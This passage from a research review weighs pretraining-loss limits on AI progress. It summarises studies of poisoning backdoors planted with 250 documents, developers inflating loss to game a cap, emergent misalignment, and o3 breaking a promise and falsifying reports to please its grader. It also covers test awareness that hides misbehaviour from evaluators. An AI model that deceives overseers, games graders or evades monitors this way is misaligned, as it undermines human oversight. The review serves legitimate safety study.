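- It misses progress outside pretraining, above all reasoning in writing before answering.
- The lowest possible loss on the test set is unknown.

It is difficult to decide how far apart to place the limits because the entropy of OpenAI's code, which is the floor for the loss, is unknown. A fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.68 nats per token removes half of the model's remaining error if that entropy is 0.60, but 17% if it is 0.30.

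### Why the loss fell faster in 2026

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two joined straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out an unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. At the new rate, the loss would fall from 0.76 to the 0.68–0.70 range within five or six months, compared with about three years at the old rate.

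From scaling laws alone, we would expect the decline in loss to slow, because steady growth in model size brings smaller and smaller reductions. For the decline to get steeper, computation has to grow faster, or methods or data have to improve.

The 0.022 is also an average over a fast period and a slow one. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5, from 2022, and GPT-4, from March 2023. Two years later o3 was at 0.902, less than 0.01 below GPT-4, and Mowshowitz sees little difference even between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out in late 2025. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model, at 0.876. The fall in 2026 therefore followed a stall of almost three years, and "seven times faster" partly reflects how badly pretraining had been going.

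In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that a stall in loss followed by a sudden fall looks like a backlog clearing. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its co-founder Greg Brockman described a model called Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then use its idle computing power for several larger runs. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 are long enough for such runs, since outside estimates put the largest at three to four months. gw calls this explanation the null hypothesis to beat and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

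OpenAI's explanation is close to gw's. In a footnote to its post, it attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to automation, though it says AI has made "meaningful design contributions" to the most recent models. OpenAI knows far more about this than anyone outside the company, but it has published no breakdown.

The evidence that AI assistance has a large effect comes from Anthropic. METR examined the company's internal data and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also concluded that AI's help with research probably explained most of the gain. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, treats this as confirmation of what the companies had been saying. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish was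 more cautious, saying that AI is speeding up the research but "it's hard to say exactly how much" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Anthropic also redacted much of the report, so others can't check the reasoning.

Anthropic's speedup also has a rival explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, so each company sped up once. If large-scale reinforcement learning caused OpenAI's speedup, it could also have caused Anthropic's later one. It can't directly explain OpenAI's falling loss, because that is the loss of models before any reinforcement learning. The two companies may well have sped up for different reasons.

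Some of the bend could be a measurement error. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the graph doesn't correct for this. If the new tokenizer needed 5% fewer tokens for the same code, GPT-4o's 0.904 would equal 0.859 per old token, and the graph would understate the progress made in 2024. Correcting for this would make the early decline steeper and the ratio of seven smaller, but it wouldn't remove a bend in February 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again around then.

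OpenAI also admits that the test set is small, and Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely. A small sample makes every loss less certain, but all the models are tested on the same code, so much of the error should cancel when we compare them. A change in the training data would be harder to rule out. If OpenAI raised the share of code in that data, the loss on code would fall without an equal gain on other text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, mentions the choice of how much code to include as a typical source of progress. OpenAI says that loss on code is a poor guide to GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data. The same problem could affect later models to a lesser degree.

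A backlog of delayed research and computing power seems the most likely main cause of the first few months of the fall in losses. The decline should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog, unless growing help from AI is driving it. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training computation, which would show how much of the fall came from scale.

### Equal losses and different abilities

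Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls the loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. As the basis for a limit, though, it doesn't register reinforcement learning. Kaplan's comparisons of loss with ability, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, are:

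| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three | 140 |

The scores come from Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI, which Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* describes as combining many benchmarks into a single scale. The notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain that it uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that places test-takers and tests on the same scale. In its usual form, a model of ability $C$ gets the following share of a benchmark right:

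$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

Here $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a$ measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores together, so not every model needs a score on every benchmark. For example, if $a$ were 0.1 and $D$ were 140, GPT-4o would get 21% and o3 71%. The units are arbitrary, and a gap of 10 points need not mean the same increase in ability everywhere on the scale. The index also depends on which benchmarks it includes, and developers may have trained towards some of them.

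GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 nats lower than GPT-4o's and scored 10 points higher. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. If a rule had barred the release of models with a loss below 0.89, OpenAI could have released o3 but not the less capable GPT-4.5.

Reinforcement learning explains only part of the 22 points, because o3 also writes out long reasoning before it answers, which uses more computation per question. In Epoch AI's analysis of the acceleration around 2024, heavier reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and written reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other, so their effects can't be separated by timing. Whatever the cause, the gain doesn't show up in the loss. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before, yet OpenAI's loss hardly changed during most of this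 faster growth.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Pachocki has described post-training as a way to draw out abilities that pretraining created, which is consistent with every number in Kaplan's table. GPT-4 could already reason usefully in steps at a loss of 0.91, and OpenAI built its reasoning models on that ability. Raschka describes the roles of pretraining and post-training similarly. If this view is right, the loss sets a ceiling on ability that developers may take years to reach, and a limit on loss would eventually limit ability too. There is no such ceiling if reinforcement learning can keep adding abilities to the same base model.

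Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave base models and their reinforcement-trained versions many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. If each attempt succeeds with probability $s$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-s)^k$$

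The trained models solved more problems than the base models when each had one attempt, but fewer when each had many. For example, a hypothetical base model with a 1% chance of solving each problem in a set would solve about 1% of them on the first attempt and 92% within 256 attempts. A trained model with a 90% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the rest would solve about 45% on the first attempt and 50% within 256.

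Yue and colleagues also calculated the perplexity of the trained models' solutions under the base models. It was low, which means the base models were already fairly likely to write those solutions. They concluded that current methods make a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already produce but don't enable it to find new ones, while distillation from a stronger teacher can.

One reply is that a correct answer doesn't prove correct reasoning. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a 64% chance of guessing the right one in 1,024 attempts. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if the answer was correct and a model that checked the reasoning accepted it. The trained models then stayed ahead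 at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They checked some solutions to hard problems by hand and found valid reasoning for most of those problems, so guessing can't explain the whole result.

Another reply is that the training was too short. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that its base model never solved in any attempt. This shows that the pattern Yue and colleagues found does not hold for all reinforcement learning, although it may describe much of the training done in 2025.

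The question is partly one of degree. A base model gives some probability to almost any text, so every solution is "latent" in it if we allow enough attempts. If training makes a one-in-a-hundred success reliable, "drawing out" is a fair description. But if the starting chance was one in a trillion, nobody could have used the ability before, so for a regulator it is new. The useful measure is how far post-training can raise a model's performance at a fixed loss. OpenAI's 22 points are a lower bound from 2025. The gains may also be uneven. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, possibly because recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions.

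### Objections to limits on loss

A research team that wants a low loss has to train a model that predicts text well, which is difficult. If a rule limited how low the loss could go, a developer would want a high loss and could easily get one by making the model predict badly. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to some real text, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

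A developer could use the idea behind the leaky model for a less conspicuous trick, training a model to give a useless token a probability of 0.1 at every step. This adds 0.105 nats to the loss, so a model with a loss of 0.76 would show 0.865, close to GPT-4.5. Excluding that token during generation would restore the original model exactly. An auditor who looked for this would find it at once. Larsen and colleagues worry more about cases where nobody can tell whether a developer is cheating, such as a switch to multi-token prediction, an odd tokenizer, or training data that happens to worsen the loss in a way that is hard to undo.

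Kaplan also objects that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning. A faulty reward can teach an agent to pursue a high score instead of the intended goal, so the cap might shift effort to the more dangerous kind of training. Kaplan adds that larger Claude models have been scoring lower on misalignment, though they are also better at noticing when they are being tested. Larsen and colleagues think post-training alone may already be enough to turn current base models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build stronger systems without exceeding the cap.

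Larsen and colleagues also point out that developers would keep discovering better algorithms while the limit held. A company that broke the agreement, or a rival that stole the methods, could then advance very quickly. They would therefore restrict research on pretraining algorithms as well. They support the proposal even without that restriction, because they think a delay is worthwhile and amending an imperfect standard is easier than creating one. Most of the objections show that a limit on loss would be insufficient, which Pachocki already allows for with the phrase "and other measurements". The exception is the objection that a limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could make a limit on loss alone worse than no limit.

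Limits on computing power, the more familiar alternative, have a similar gap. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and many took far fewer. Better methods get more out of each operation, which a limit on loss would capture but a limit on operations would not. Kaplan prefers a combination of capability tests after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors inside the companies. Kaplan also wants developers to wait before using a new model internally to build its successor. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), which appeared two days later, likewise gives AI's share of development work and progress in monitoring at least as much weight as the usual measures of performance.

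### Comparing losses between companies

Establishing a common limit would require a common measurement, which the published curves don't provide. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, each company tests its models on its own code, so only the slopes are comparable. Even that comparison is doubtful, because codebases may contain different amounts of boilerplate. If half the tokens in one codebase are boilerplate that any model predicts almost perfectly, an improvement on the other half will look only half as large. Measuring loss in bits per byte would correct for different tokenizers but not for different amounts of boilerplate.

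Microsoft is the exception, having tested its base model MAI-2 on OpenAI's test set with OpenAI's permission. The model scored 0.819. The two companies also use the same tokenizer. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, puts MAI-2 in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. He calls Microsoft's access to the test set a special case and expects that wider comparisons will need bits per byte and different test sets.

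Larsen and colleagues think that a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. It would have to keep the text secret, since a developer that trained on it would get a misleadingly low loss. A shared test still wouldn't measure models evenly if their training data differed. For example, if the test included some of OpenAI's code and OpenAI trained on other parts of the same codebase, its models would have learned the house style, which would give them an advantage over Microsoft's.

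For this reason, Patel and Han (2026) ruled out loss on a fixed data set as their measure when they compared training methods and public data collections from 2019 to 2025 in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models on combinations of the two and judged them by average score on 10 benchmarks. Better data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in computation, and better models and training methods helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase. If that also holds for much larger models, most of the progress in pretraining methods comes from changes in data, which make losses hardest to compare.

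## Evidence on safety: what loss says about behaviour

OpenAI's proposal to limit loss depends on the link between loss and ability. Whether a model with a lower loss is also more likely to lie or help someone commit a crime is a separate question. Two arguments about this predate most of the evidence, and they imply different things about what a very good text predictor would be like.

### A predictor with no goal of its own

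According to the simulator view, which spread among AI safety researchers from 2022, a model trained only to predict text has no aims. It writes whatever character the prompt calls for, much as the laws of physics apply equally to a thief and a police officer. If a story has a smuggler trying to cross a border, the model writes both the smuggler's plan and the guard's questions, and it has the smuggler caught if such stories usually end that way.

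Teacher forcing supports this view. During pretraining, the model's output never becomes part of its input, so it would gain nothing by steering a text towards something easier to predict. An agent that cared about accurate prediction would have a reason to write dull, repetitive text, but next-token training never rewards this. Training does reward computing things that help predict later tokens, as the pre-caching experiments showed, but it doesn't reward changing those tokens. On this view, a very low loss means the model produces more lifelike characters, some of them possibly dangerous, without becoming more purposeful itself.

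However, even if training doesn't reward a goal, a model might still have one. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a study of how to use predictors safely, lists as one risk that the predictor is a deceptive agent. Such an agent could predict text well in order to be deployed, and its loss would look like any other model's.

The same work describes a risk that remains even if the model is purely a predictor. To get better work than people usually produce, a user has to prompt for an unlikely text, and the model then has to predict what kind of author could have written it. Suppose a prompt contains the start of a brilliant proof that would appear in one in a million documents written by humans, but one in a hundred written by a superhuman AI. If the model initially gave a 0.1% probability that such an AI wrote the document, Bayes' rule raises this to 91%. The model would then continue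 the proof as that AI would, whatever the AI's aims. A weak predictor couldn't write the proof whichever author it predicted, so this risk should grow as loss falls.

### Why prediction can be harder than writing

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting what people write can take more intelligence than writing it. For example, a web page might list products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. Whoever made the list only had to multiply, but a model that reads the product first has to factor it, which is much harder. Similarly, a model has to understand a particular writer well to predict which mistakes they will make. It need not be equally prone to those mistakes, just as an actor can reproduce someone's mistakes without sharing the tendency to make them. People also spend hours revising text that the model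 must predict in one pass per token.

This argument implies that a model with a very low loss could be more capable than the people whose text it predicts. Yudkowsky adds that it would be surprising if such a system thought as humans do. If it doesn't, we could infer little about the system from a friendly character in its output.

The argument shows that a model can keep lowering its loss by improving beyond human ability, but not how far training will get. There are about 404 million ten-digit primes, so a model that can't factor the product incurs a loss of roughly 20 nats on the first prime in each line. If such a line appeared once in every billion tokens, learning to factor would lower the average loss by about 0.00000002 nats per token. Training is much more likely to teach skills that help with a lot of text.

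Readers on LessWrong disagree about how much Yudkowsky's argument shows. One reviewer accepts that the training task is prediction but points out that this doesn't settle how a trained model works, so the title claims more than the argument supports. The reviewer also considered the debate academic by 2024, because developers no longer trained models only to predict human text. A commenter defending Yudkowsky replies that practically every task, including chess and calculating digits of π, leaves room for better-than-human performance, and that many people get this wrong.

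The simulator view is about the text a model produces, and Yudkowsky's argument is about the computation behind it, so both could be largely right. Neither gives a reason to expect lower loss to make a model honest.

### Changing what the model reads

As a model's loss falls, its probabilities move closer to those of its training text, whatever that text contains. Suppose the text includes passages in which an AI system has a chance to deceive its owners, and the system does so in 30% of them. A perfect predictor continuing such passages would write that the system deceives its owners 30% of the time. A poor predictor might do so more or less often, and improving it would move the figure towards 30%, not zero. To get closer to zero, developers have to change the training text or train the model further after pretraining.

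An early sign of the problem came from TruthfulQA, a 2021 test made up of questions that many people get wrong because of popular misconceptions. The larger models of the time were generally less truthful on it than the smaller ones. That pattern is now mainly of historical interest. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 in 2023, the base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but post-training improved its answers a great deal.

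*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested how discussion of AI in pretraining data affects a model's behaviour. The study varied the amount of this discussion in the data used to pretrain models with 6.9 billion parameters. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions, made the models behave noticeably worse. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but didn't eliminate them.

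This is stronger evidence than a comparison of public models, because Tice and colleagues deliberately changed the data. The result also fits the simulator view, in which an AI assistant is one of the characters a model has learned from its training text. If text about AI makes up a small share of the training data, two models could have nearly the same average loss and very different misalignment scores. But a model with 6.9 billion parameters is small by current standards, and leading developers do far more post-training, so the effect left in their models could be smaller.

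Developers can also leave dangerous text out of the pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered out documents about dangerous biology. The resulting models did much worse on questions about the subject than models trained on unfiltered data, but about as well on unrelated tests. They were also hard to teach the subject later. They could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so filtering doesn't protect against a model that can look the information up. Loss on general text would hardly differ between the filtered and unfiltered models, since few ordinary documents depend on knowledge of dangerous biology.

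### A trigger hidden in 250 documents

Someone who wants to tamper with a model can publish web pages and hope that a developer trains on them. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the success of such an attack depends on the number of malicious documents in the training text rather than their percentage. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage, which would make large models very hard to attack.

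In their main experiment, each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to make a model write normally until the trigger appeared and then write gibberish. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. They had each model continue ordinary passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, enough to make the text noticeably worse.

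The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter model.

A change of this kind barely affects the average loss. If learning the trigger lowered the loss on every poisoned token by 10 nats, the 13-billion-parameter model's average loss over its training text would fall by 0.000016 nats. A clean test set doesn't contain the trigger, so the loss there need not change at all, just as the loss couldn't be used to distinguish the two leaky models.

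Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other behaviours:

- They resumed the pretraining of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples it had seen, not on their share of the data.
- They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Using 100,000 clean examples instead of 1,000 hardly changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. Without the trigger the model still refused, and its scores on standard benchmarks were about the same as those of a model fine-tuned on clean data.

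Further pretraining on clean text gradually weakened the language trigger. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a trigger planted in pretraining would survive realistic post-training, and earlier studies are inconclusive. Writing gibberish or German is a simple response to a trigger, and an attacker who wanted an agent to sabotage its work only in certain situations might need many more documents.

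### Different behaviour from the same base model

Post-training can change a model's behaviour without changing the base model's loss. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws that it didn't mention to the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to some questions that had nothing to do with programming, a result they called emergent misalignment. This didn't happen when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a class, so the flawed code alone wasn't the cause, and the model had apparently generalised from the deception.

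Reinforcement learning raises a related worry, which is that a model might learn to please its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, instead of doing what users and developers intend. The two aims usually call for the same answer, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believes about the grader:

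1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world in which the grader rewards one thing and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. A second set reversed the two preferences.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set, using the ordinary next-token loss. The documents described preferences but never showed a model acting on them.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks. If a copy's behaviour followed whatever it had learned about the grader, they took this as a sign of reward-seeking.

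Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might disbelieve it or recognize a test.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Because the stages came from one run on one model, differences in pretraining loss can't explain differences in their behaviour. Most tests used harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model sided more with the grader as training went on. Its behaviour changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership.

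They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a certain file-editing tool, and then faced a programming task that it could complete only by breaking the promise. These are the shares of runs in which it did so:

| Stage of training | Taught that the grader rewards finishing the task | Taught that the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
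| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The last column compares the two shares after converting each share $R$ to $\log\frac{R}{1-R}$, which gives more weight to small changes near 0% or 100%. In one late run, the model recalled that OpenAI's leadership regarded a broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that unit tests would decide the grade, made the promise and broke it. In a second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports to regulators, beliefs about the grader also had a much larger effect at the late stage.

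The gaps in conflicts between users and leadership hardly moved, although they should also have widened if later models were absorbing the documents better. The method identified the right target in most checks on models deliberately trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. The exception was the user-pleasing model, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests. The method also detected a difference in two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on programming tests. On one programming test, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

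The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The versions tested had no safety training, so the results don't describe the released o3. But they show that honesty can depend heavily on what a model believes its grader rewards, and that this dependence can grow during reinforcement learning while the pretraining loss stays fixed.

### Larger models and lower misalignment scores

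The best evidence that better pretraining goes with better behaviour comes from Anthropic's automated tests for misalignment, where a lower score is better. According to IT之家, scores fall as the pretrained model gets larger: 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Sonnet 5, an earlier model, also fits the pattern. *Claude Sonnet 5 Is Not Frontier But Has Its Uses* quotes Anthropic as finding that it did substantially better than Sonnet 4.6 on the company's automated audit but worse than more capable recent models.

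These figures count against the idea that a stronger predictor must behave worse, but they are weak evidence that a lower loss makes a model behave better. The sample is only four models, and they are compared by size, not by loss. All four also had post-training, which may have differed between them or worked better on the larger ones. To isolate the effect of pretraining, Anthropic would have to give identical post-training to base models with different losses.

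The score may also partly measure ability. The same article on Sonnet 5 says that an alignment test checks whether a model does what its developers want, so we should expect a smaller model to do worse. A model that misunderstands an instruction can break a rule without any tendency to deceive.

A model's awareness that it is being tested is a more serious problem, because it can lower the score without changing what the model does elsewhere. Suppose a small model and a large one both misbehave in 1% of cases when they recognize a test and in 5% otherwise. If the small model recognizes 40% of tests and the large one 80%, they will misbehave in 3.4% and 1.8% of tests, respectively. The large model will look almost twice as safe, though the two are equally likely to misbehave in real use.

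Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, which tempted the model to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. The blogger Simon Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model often wrote that it was in a test, and that Anthropic expected it was also aware of this in many cases where it didn't write so. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* reports that when Anthropic suppressed the internal activity representing test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misaligned behaviour became modestly more common. Test awareness therefore made that model look somewhat better than it was, but probably didn't account for most of its good behaviour. The effect could be larger or smaller in Fable 5.2.

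A falling loss may make such scores harder to trust. In OpenAI's post, Pachocki expects the main methods of checking alignment to get worse as losses approach 0.68 to 0.70, and models to become more aware of tests and training. Kaplan, whose post IT之家 summarizes, partly agrees. Models with stronger pretraining can do more of their reasoning internally, where a monitor can't read it, and Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. Kaplan still thinks that models used as monitors can catch specific kinds of misconduct, such as escaping from a restricted test environment or tampering with an evaluation, if developers make the monitors more capable as the monitored models get larger.
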